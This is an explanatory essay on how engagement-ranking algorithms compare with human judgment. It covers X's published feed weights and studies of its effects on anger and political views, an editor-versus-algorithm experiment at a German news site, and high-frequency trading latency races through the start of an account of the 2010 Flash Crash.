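X published its current weights on August 13, 2026, along with the code for its filters. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, said outsiders could run parts of the system themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. The penalties were much larger, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

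X's code multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of an action, not by a count of actions, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Some readers of the code had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added this explanation the next day. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005.

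X uses other numbers in the release to steer the feed away from the highest predicted engagement. Posts by strangers keep only 75% of their score. Each additional post by the same author keeps a smaller share of its score, down to a minimum of 25%, and a separate step spreads out similar posts. X also lifts some new posts by small accounts to around fifteenth place. These rules may reflect restraint, or simply a belief that a monotonous feed eventually drives people away.

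X's staff have kept adjusting the weights. By early December they had raised the penalty for "not interested" four times, to −55.72, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. But the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79, because the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. X says the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with these labels. This would address the kind of gaming that Facebook invited when it gave comments a high weight, but Mick could not confirm that the rule was active because a switch was missing from the public code.

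Published code is limited evidence, even with the weights. Gregor Wiedemann and other experts considered X's code not very meaningful because the feed now depends mostly on AI trained on unknown data, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Anyone could find the 2023 boost for paying subscribers by reading the code, but a preference that a transformer learned from users' behavior doesn't appear there. Researchers have to look for it in what the feed shows people.

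### How the algorithm's choices differ from the latest posts

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023, when the ranked feed still ran on the older code. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them, while covering the page so they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

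The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the average from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. The tweets also expressed more hostility toward the political side the author opposed, whether or not the reader belonged to it, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The language model GPT-4 labeled the same tweets and gave broadly similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend only on how partisan readers interpret a tweet.

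The researchers expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users return. Participants felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had already found that the ranked feed increases time spent on the platform. For politics, then, the ranking raised the metric while giving people less of what they said they wanted, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Across all tweets, it raised the metric and gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted.

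Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap by surveying 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and comparing the answers with the values expressed in each person's two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be in "For You" than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to users' tendency to engage more with content they disagree with. An algorithm that treats every reply as a sign of interest will then show them more of that content.

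An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed for each participant. They scored each of the participant's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's selection, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

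However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came mostly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers may just have removed what annoyed them. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't get the extra exposure to their own side. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote.

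The audit also measured only immediate reactions. People who feel worse about the other party just after reading an angry tweet may not feel that way a month later. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated ten tweets from each feed one by one instead of scrolling past most of them.

### Seven weeks on a different feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested for longer-term effects in the summer of 2023. They recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. At the start, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the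 effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

The table gives the effect of switching in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
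| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching engagement ranking on are statistically significant at the 5% level except the last, which falls just short. None of the effects of switching it off is significant.

Switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also shifted an overall index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much more warmly they felt toward one party than the other (affective polarization), or their well-being.

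These changes in opinion are small but large enough to matter if they hold across millions of users. A ranking system built to predict engagement also moved people's views on a war and a criminal investigation, although none of its published weights are for either topic. That matters more to the question of restraint than whether a conservative shift is harmful, which depends on one's politics.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organizations, but their study doesn't settle whether anyone at X intended this. The experiment took place after Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. They also cite earlier work which found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. So part of the tilt plausibly came from pursuing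 engagement, without a political decision by the owner. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to change the algorithm's weights one at a time, which only X can do on the live platform.

Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. The proposed explanation is that people start to follow activists they see in the ranked feed. They still see posts from those accounts after moving to the chronological feed, so the earlier ranking continues to affect what they read.

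This is plausible, although the direct evidence is thinner than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Among people who began on the chronological feed, the follow data cover only 556 participants, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The two starting groups may also have differed, because three quarters of participants were on X's default and the rest had a different setting, perhaps because they disliked the ranking or cared more about whom they followed. Random assignment makes each column of the table reliable for the people in it, but it doesn't guarantee that the same person would respond as in the left column one year and as in the right column the next.

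### Why the Meta experiment found no change in attitudes

The best-known earlier experiment took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the change lowered engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Many people took this as good news about algorithms.

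The two studies' results conflict much less than their headlines do. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it and found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they did this on X. If earlier exposure has lasting effects on the accounts people follow and the opinions they hold, switching the algorithm off will show no effect even when the algorithm has had one. In both studies, feed ranking didn't change affective polarization. On X, it did affect views about policy priorities and recent events, which are probably less fixed than party loyalty.

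The platforms differ too. A ranked feed of friends' posts may change political views less than one full of political activists' posts. Meta's experiment also ran while Facebook was preparing and using its emergency measures for the election, including the temporary boost for mainstream publishers, so the ranking that researchers switched off may have been milder than usual.

A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Another independent experiment, from 2025, isolated one change by using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down within X's ranked feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this influenced affective polarization, or how people feel about the other party. Extreme content can therefore affect those feelings, even though replacing the whole ranked feed had no such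 effect in the larger studies.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what people post. Milli and colleagues make this point about both the Meta study and their own. When a few thousand people switch feeds, everyone else keeps writing for the algorithm. The Polish party that told Facebook it had turned negative to suit the new ranking would have stayed just as negative, and its posts would have reached people on both feeds. If ranking made the whole platform angrier, comparing two groups of its users would miss most of the change.

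### An unranked feed has no editor either

X's chronological feed removes both engagement ranking and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The additional anger that Milli and colleagues find in the ranked feed may therefore come partly from how the software orders posts and partly from its search for posts outside the user's chosen accounts. Both are ways of pursuing engagement, so the comparison is still a fair test of the system X built, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know which part to change.

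The chronological feed also follows a rule, though a very simple one. It favors whoever posted last, and therefore whoever posts most often. Partisan clusters can form even on simulated platforms that have no ranking algorithm.

The experiments compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which involves almost no selection. For the hypothesis about human judgment, the most important limit is that neither feed has a person selecting posts. As at Facebook, nobody had ever done that job by hand. The experiments give good evidence that ranking by engagement shows people angrier posts and weaker evidence that it shifts their opinions. They can't establish whether an editor with the same target and the same figures would have stopped sooner.

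In the simulated feed based on stated preferences, readers had a say over each tweet, which made them the closest to an editor in these studies. They chose a calmer feed than the algorithm had, but they kept the attacks on their opponents.

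## A German news site: an editor compared with an algorithm

A person traditionally decides what readers see on a newspaper's homepage, unlike on Facebook or X. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reported an experiment in which a large German news site let an algorithm make one of those decisions on some visits and an editor make it on others. The site had the same owners, journalists and competitors in both cases, so none of these can explain a difference in clicks.

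The site had more than 20 million visitors a month and covered mainly politics, finance and sports. It had no paywall and relied mostly on advertising, so it had a strong incentive to attract clicks.

### One slot on the homepage

The homepage listed about 80 articles in a single column, and an editor set their order. From December 2017 to May 2018, software randomly assigned each of about 155 million visits to either the editor's page or the algorithm's page. On the algorithm's page, the top three articles stayed where the editor had put them, and the algorithm moved one of the remaining articles into the fourth slot, typically from ten places further down. The other articles kept their order. The same reader might get the editor's page in the morning and the algorithm's page at lunchtime. The site didn't tell readers about the experiment.

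The site's data scientists adapted a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. It predicted clicks on categories of articles, some of them very narrow. If 30% of a reader's past clicks were on soccer, compared with 10% of everyone's, then by this measure the reader had three times the average interest in soccer. The algorithm combined figures like this with what all readers were clicking on at the time, and chose an article from the category with the highest predicted click rate. For a reader with no history, it used only other people's current clicks.

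### Who got more clicks

The fourth slot received about 28 clicks per 1,000 visits. The table shows how the algorithm's clicks on that slot compared with the editor's.

| Comparison | Algorithm's clicks relative to the editor's |
|---|---|
| Simple average over all visits | −1.1% |
| Each reader's visits compared with the same reader's other visits | about +4% |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
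| Six days when the algorithm's personal data were out of date | −11% |

The editor did better in the first row and the algorithm did better in the second because the second row leaves out people who visited only once. The algorithm had no personal data on them, and it did much worse than the editor with new readers. So the site would have lost a few clicks by automating the slot for everyone, and gained about one click per 1,000 visits by automating it for returning readers. Claussen and colleagues emphasize the 4% gain, but two of their alternative statistical models estimate it at about 2.5% and 1.5%.

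Researchers can guard against choosing a favorable analysis by registering their plans before they see the data. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen 2019), the registration for this experiment, listed clicks as the main outcome but was filed more than a year after the experiment ended. It therefore offers little protection on a question where the method determines whether the answer is positive or negative.

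The results are clearer when readers are grouped by number of visits than when they are averaged together. The editor did better with people who had visited up to three times. The algorithm did better after about five visits, and its lead grew little after about 50. Clicks on the rest of the page also fell when the algorithm had little data on a reader and rose as it gathered more.

A programming error showed how quickly the data became outdated. The code was set to load only data from 2017, so the algorithm received no new information about individual readers for the first six days of January 2018. It fell behind the editor, and the gap widened each day. Its performance dropped less for readers with long histories.

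The editor also had an advantage when the news was surprising, since an editor can recognize a big story before anyone has clicked on it. On about a fifth of days, demand for at least one topic was exceptionally high. On those days the algorithm got about one fewer click per 1,000 visits than the editor, and on other days it got about one more. When interest in German gold medals surged during the 2018 Winter Olympics, the algorithm fell well behind on sports articles. Surprising political news reduced the algorithm's lead on politics articles but didn't eliminate it.

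These figures come from the 2021 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024, *Management Science*), reports the same general pattern but gives neither the 4% nor the 18.5%, so both are best treated as working-paper estimates. It adds that the best combination of editor and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%. Such a combination would, for instance, use the editor's choice where personal data are scarce and the algorithm's where they are plentiful. This estimate treats the editor as a second way to predict clicks, so it doesn't show what would happen if editors could reject the algorithm's choices for other reasons.

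### Narrower reading

Claussen and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm narrowed what people read. For each reader, they squared each topic's share of clicks and added the squares. Someone who reads only sports scores 1, and someone who divides their clicks equally among four topics scores 0.25. The algorithm raised this measure of concentration by 6% for clicks on the fourth slot. The effect grew as people visited more often and was larger for those whose reading was already narrow.

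The click metric doesn't capture this drawback, but it may be a small one. The fourth slot attracted only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the result is weak evidence about anyone's overall news reading. It also doesn't prove that the editor was protecting variety, because an editor who shows everyone the same page can't tailor it to a sports fan, whatever the editor's motives.

Personalization doesn't always have this effect. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, which ran for 34 days from late November 2023. Editors placed the first four articles and a few others by hand. Software ranked the rest by popularity, recency and recent click rates. For half the subscribers, a prediction of each person's interest also made up 20% of the ranking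 score.

Those subscribers read a wider variety of articles. They also saw about 12% fewer articles but clicked roughly the same number of times (339,000 compared with 336,000), so personalization mainly helped them find articles they wanted to read sooner.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Aftenposten added personalization to a ranking that already favored popular articles, while the German site replaced an editor's choice. Aftenposten's software gave personal interest only a modest weight. Editors decided which articles it could rank, following rules that required a minimum number of opinion pieces and other types of article. A team that included a deputy manager from the news desk had set the weight low, partly because readers might otherwise miss important news outside their usual interests. The team exercised restraint when it set the objective,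 which didn't require anyone to review each choice.

### How many clicks did the editor give up?

The experiment recorded what the editor chose, but not how many clicks the editor could have gained by pursuing clicks alone. The 4% gain therefore doesn't measure how many clicks were lost to the editor's judgment. The made-up editors below would have produced the same data.

| Clicks per 1,000 visits | Editor who wants only clicks | Editor who holds back |
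|---|---|---|
| Best the editor could do | 28 | 32 |
| Given up for other reasons | 0 | 4 |
| Recorded for the editor | 28 | 28 |
| Recorded for the algorithm | 29 | 29 |

The first editor shows no restraint but has less information than the algorithm. The second gives up an eighth of the available clicks. The algorithm gets one more click than either editor, so the measured gap could greatly understate restraint or have nothing to do with restraint.

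Most of the indirect evidence favors the explanation based on information. The algorithm's advantage depended on personal data, which the editor couldn't have used because everyone saw the same version of the editor's page. Without those data, the algorithm and the editor faced much the same task of guessing what the average reader would click on, and the editor did it better. More experienced editors also got more clicks than less experienced ones, according to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. So what editors at this site learned on the job helped them, on balance, to attract readers. This doesn't rule out restraint, because a skilled editor might beat a crude algorithm while still holding back.

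Claussen and colleagues think the editor and the algorithm had similar aims, because the site's staff watched its traffic figures closely and the topics that editors favored on the homepage also drew the most clicks. The clicks are weaker evidence than they seem, since articles get clicks partly by being on the homepage. The staff's attention to traffic is more persuasive, and would make these editors a poor example of people who ignore the numbers. In some newsrooms, people have chased click counts without any algorithm choosing the stories.

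Journalists and editors may have exercised some restraint before the algorithm placed any articles. Journalists had written all the articles, and editors had chosen the 80 or so that went on the homepage. If someone had rejected a cruel story or toned down a misleading headline, readers of both versions benefited. The algorithm could only move approved articles up the page, which limited the harm it could do. The experiment therefore tests what happens when editors no longer decide placement but still decide what to publish.

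The financial stakes were low too. Claussen and colleagues estimated that a 3.75% increase in clicks across the whole site would bring in about $18,000 a month in advertising revenue, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. Even if the editor's restraint accounted for all of that 3.75%, the lost revenue would have been small for a site with 120 million clicks a month. An editor might behave differently if a decision put jobs at risk.

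### What would separate restraint from ignorance

A better experiment would add two groups of editors. The first would spend some shifts trying only to maximize clicks, with no new information. Any clicks they gained over their usual shifts would show how many they normally give up by using their judgment. The second would work as usual but see the algorithm's forecasts, and their results would show how much of the original difference came from missing information.

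Researchers would also need to know what the editors valued besides clicks. Suppose an editor sees a forecast of 30 clicks for a celebrity story and 25 for a report on hospital closures, and chooses the report. If an independent panel had rated the report more important, the editor would appear to have given up five clicks for the extra importance. Over thousands of choices, researchers could estimate how many clicks editors will give up for each extra point of importance. The panel should rate articles without seeing the forecasts, because important stories are often also popular.

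Aftenposten already records something similar. When journalists publish an article, they rate its importance with an "initial news value", which the ranking software combines with the article's age to calculate a recency score. Adding personalization reduced that score's weight from 25% to 20%. Holzleitner and colleagues tracked the variety and popularity of what people saw and read, but news value wasn't among their main measures. Comparing the average news value of the articles each group saw would show whether personalization pushed important stories down the page.

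One journalist's number may not be reliable, however. In *Public Service Algorithm*, a European Broadcasting Union study, Mel and Noir (2025) had 27 experienced editors rate 30 articles for depth of analysis, attention to under-reported communities, relevance across borders and constructive approaches to problems. The highest and lowest ratings of an article were typically about two points apart on a scale up to five, although editors agreed more about articles they rated low. Averaging several ratings would help. But none of the four criteria covers misleading headlines or stories that exploit someone's grief, which a restrained editor might reject.

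Language models could produce such ratings for every article. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on expert ratings can now score articles at almost no cost, though the scores will reflect the judgment of whoever supplied the ratings. The paper also describes research on newspaper paywalls showing that engagement data severely understate readers' demand for investigative journalism. An editor who puts an investigation above a more clickable story may therefore be serving the newspaper's long-term business. Researchers would need to track subscriptions or return visits, as well as clicks, before counting that choice as restraint.

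## High-frequency trading: the race for speed

In financial trading, machines took over work that people used to do, then sped it up until no person could take part. People on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). High-frequency trading firms now use programs that send and cancel orders within millionths of a second.

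### Order books and market makers

Someone who wants to sell a stock can send the exchange an offer, such as 1,000 shares at $500.02 each. If nobody will pay that much yet, the offer waits in the order book, the exchange's list of outstanding orders. Other traders see these waiting orders as quotes. The bid is the highest price anyone will pay, the ask is the lowest price anyone will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Market makers are firms that post both a bid and an ask, so investors don't have to wait for someone who wants the opposite trade. In return, these firms hope to earn the spread. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If several waiting orders could fill the same trade, the one with the best price goes first, and if their prices are equal, the oldest goes first.

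### How a stale quote starts a race

Prices in different markets are linked. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index trades near New York, for example, while futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. With made-up prices, a race between the two might go like this:

1. A market maker thinks the fund is worth $500.01 a share. It bids $500.00 and asks $500.02, for 1,000 shares each way.
2. The futures price jumps in Chicago. Any firm watching both markets can calculate that the fund is now worth $500.06.
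3. The market maker's ask is now out of date, or stale. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while nine other firms send orders to buy at $500.02.
4. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is the cancellation, nobody trades. If it is a buy order, the buyer gains $40 and the market maker loses $40.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race nine times in ten. It loses an average of $36 per jump, and each sniper gains an average of $4.

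Investors pay for this. The market maker could have earned $4 as a sniper, so it will post quotes only if the spread earns enough to cover the $36 loss plus that $4. If ordinary investors trade 4,000 shares between jumps, the market maker needs one cent per share, which is the distance from $500.01 to either quote. In this example the race accounts for the whole spread. Real spreads also cover other costs, such as the risk of trading with someone who has private information.

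### Why no firm can slow down alone

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on the design of exchanges. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one by one, so one firm always comes first, even when ten firms see the same news at the same instant with the same equipment. That firm can profit from news that shouldn't make anyone a profit, because everyone received it at once.

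The traders' motives make little difference. A market maker that doesn't want to snipe anyone still needs speed to cancel its own quotes. A sniper that drops out on principle gives up $4 per jump, but nearly all of that goes to the eight remaining snipers, and the market maker's average loss falls only from $36 to about $35.56.

Conversely, a firm with a slightly faster connection can win every race until its rivals buy the same one. Then each firm is back to one chance in ten, with higher costs. All of them would be better off if none had bought it, but any one of them would profit by breaking an agreement not to buy it. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) discusses one such investment, a $300 million fiber-optic cable between New York and Chicago that a company completed in 2010. The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13, but microwave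 links were soon faster.

Budish and colleagues tested their account on arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the fund that tracks the index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, while the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. The number of opportunities rose and fell mainly with market volatility. They estimated that this single trade was worth about $75 million a year.

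Competition normally reduces an easy profit. Here it shortened the time available to collect the profit but left the amount about the same, as one would expect if the profit comes from the exchange's rules. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so by the 2005 figure they were already too slow for the typical opportunity when the data began.

### Counting the races

One trade between two markets is weak evidence about the total. Ordinary market records are not much help either, because a firm that tries to hit a stale quote and arrives too late leaves no trace in the order book. But the exchange sends that firm a failure notice, and Aquilina and colleagues obtained these messages from the London Stock Exchange through Britain's financial regulator. They had about 2.2 billion messages covering 350 stocks over 43 trading days in 2015.

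They counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same stock at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade rather than cancel an order, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the later firm couldn't have been reacting to the earlier one. If messages had arrived at random, a typical large stock would have had one or two such coincidences a day. The average stock among Britain's 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.

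The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. For each large stock, races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the day and accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races. Firms trading against a quote won about nine races in ten, and firms canceling their own quotes won about one in ten.

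The average race was worth about £2. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42 pence per £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that trading would be 17% cheaper for investors without these races. The results depend heavily on how close together in time messages have to be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed between messages | Share of trading volume in races | Reduction in trading costs without races | Implied worldwide profits, 2018 |
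|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main definition (about 200 microseconds on average) | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures are rougher than the British ones. They come from applying a rate measured in London in 2015 to stock markets with different structures, including the American one, where the same stock trades on many more venues and there may be more races. They also leave out futures, currencies and options. And they measure what firms won rather than what was wasted. Some of the money pays for cables, antennas and engineers that would have little use without the race, and the rest moves from investors to trading firms.

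A lobbyist for high-frequency traders once called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, while the writer Michael Lewis called the market rigged. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. The cost of latency arbitrage is too small to worry a household saving for retirement, but large for a pension fund that trades billions.

### What investors gained from automation

Trading became much cheaper as machines replaced people. The best-known evidence comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began using software to publish new quotes that people had previously sent out by hand. The exchange introduced the software a few stocks at a time, so Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld could compare stocks with and without it. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), they found that the software increased algorithmic trading and narrowed spreads on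 large stocks, and that quotes came to reflect new information better.

Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan reported in 2014 that high-frequency traders on Nasdaq tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. This makes prices more accurate, but the traders anticipated changes only a few seconds ahead. It is hard to see who outside the market benefits from learning a price a few seconds sooner.

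These findings are compatible with a costly race, because spreads can be far narrower than they were under human dealers and still be wider than they need to be. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the middle of the 2000s, while the race went from milliseconds to microseconds in roughly the decade before 2021. The early savings are therefore a good argument for electronic markets but a poor one for the latest gains in speed.

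More speed can still help investors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Menkveld and Marius Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers correct stale quotes sooner but also exposes them to more sniping. In the model, spreads widen only if news arrives often relative to how often ordinary investors do.

### Changing the rules of the race

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, instead of processing each message on arrival. In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its stale ask. If it didn't, the nine snipers would have to outbid one another in the same auction. They would push the price up toward $500.06, so the market maker would sell at about the right price.

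If trades were batched every tenth of a second, being 5 microseconds faster would matter only if the news broke in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, a chance of 1 in 20,000. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) also argued, in a letter to the US futures regulator, that continuous trading rests on an implicit assumption that computers are infinitely fast, and that batching takes their real limits into account.

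A speed bump delays orders instead. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fiber-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. Delaying everyone equally wouldn't change who came first, so IEX also uses software that detects when prices are moving on other exchanges and updates orders already waiting on the exchange without the delay. The quote a sniper is aiming at often changes while the sniper's order is still in the coil.

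*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines a third approach, using evidence from blockchain markets. Traders would still compete for the same profits, but they would bid money for the right to go first instead of buying faster equipment.

### Adoption by late 2026

Continuous trading remains the standard. Several European venues also run periodic auctions, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). These auctions grew after European rules capped trading in "dark" venues, which don't display their quotes, so their growth isn't clear evidence that investors were trying to escape the speed race.

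In the United States, the main contest has been over IEX's plan to bring its speed bump to options. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the plan in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *IEX Wins SEC Approval for New Venue Looking to Upend Options*, 2025). Citadel Securities, a market maker, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. InvestmentNews puts the firm's share of options volume at 30% (*Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump*, 2026). Citadel disputed that latency arbitrage exists in options markets, and its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, told the judges that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026).

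Scalia had a point about who benefits first, because the design protects firms that post quotes from firms that trade against those quotes. Investors gain only if competition forces the protected firms to narrow their spreads. The court still rejected all of Citadel's arguments on May 29, 2026. In the opinion, published in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage. That is close to the worldwide estimate by Aquilina and colleagues, which covers stocks but not options. In October, OCC (2026), a clearing house for options, announced that it would settle trades for the new exchange.

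Other newcomers still advertise speed. In November 2026, Options Xchange Group (2026) announced plans for two options exchanges. One will rank orders by price and then by time, for customers who want "deterministic, low-latency execution". The other will divide trades among the firms quoting the best price, which exchanges have traditionally done in proportion to the size of each firm's quote. Dividing trades makes being first in the queue less valuable, but it doesn't by itself stop traders from racing to hit a stale quote.

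Exchanges have a financial reason to keep the race going. They sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites later work by Budish and others that attributes the slow adoption of batch auctions to this income. Unlike a trading firm, an exchange could end the race on its own market, but it would give up a product that its customers have to buy.

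### What automation changed

Traders sought profit long before they had algorithms, and some were already sniping. In the 1990s, day traders known as "SOES bandits", after Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System, watched their screens for dealers who were slow to update a quote and traded against them by hand. The dealers complained bitterly. The bandits were a small group and don't prove how most traders behaved, but they show that people will pick off stale quotes when the rules let them.

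The rule that rewards being first also dates from the era of human trading, according to Aquilina and colleagues, who observe that computers apply it much more literally. Human traders would not have noticed a lead of a few microseconds, but a computer can detect it and award the whole trade to the faster firm, so firms began to pay to gain microseconds.

Trading at this speed made case-by-case judgment impossible. Light travels only two or three kilometers in 10 microseconds, and a person would need about 20,000 times as long to react. A firm that asked an employee to approve each order would lose every race. There are therefore no overrides to study, and nobody can measure how often a human trader would have passed up the same opportunities.

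People still choose what kind of business the programs carry out. In races, two of the six fastest firms in London traded against about £2 of other firms' quotes for every £3 of their own quotes that others traded against. For the other four, the ratio was about £5 to £1. The difference probably reflects what each firm was good at more than any scruple, but it shows that firms under the same competitive pressure could follow different strategies.

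On the whole, competition explains this case better than a loss of human restraint does. The sniper who dropped out on principle saved the market maker 44 cents, and a human sniper would have saved no more than that. Automation made the race faster and much more expensive, and it excluded anyone who wanted time to think before trading. Batch auctions would remove most of the profit from sniping, but algorithms would still make every decision, because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to consider a trade.

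## The Flash Crash, Knight Capital and the closed New York trading floor

Even when trading is too fast for people to approve each order, they can choose a program's goal, limit its trading in advance or shut it down. Accidents in 2010 and 2012 tested those controls. In 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sent home some of the last people who still traded American stocks face to face, which let economists measure what those traders had contributed.

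### A sale tied to volume

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. That September, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the standard account of this "Flash Crash" as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Prices were already volatile, and buyers scarce, when a mutual fund company set out at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was meant to protect the company's shares against a fall. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

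Tying sales to trading volume is usually sensible, because a large seller wants to avoid pushing the price down and a busy market can normally absorb more. But high volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. This added to the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.

Suppose, for illustration, that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. The algorithm then sells 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 extra contracts in the next minute, and those sales add volume too. The total is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 1.8, so the feedback nearly doubles the selling. If each contract changed hands 12 times, each round of selling would be larger than the last (12 × 0.09 = 1.08) until the order ran out.

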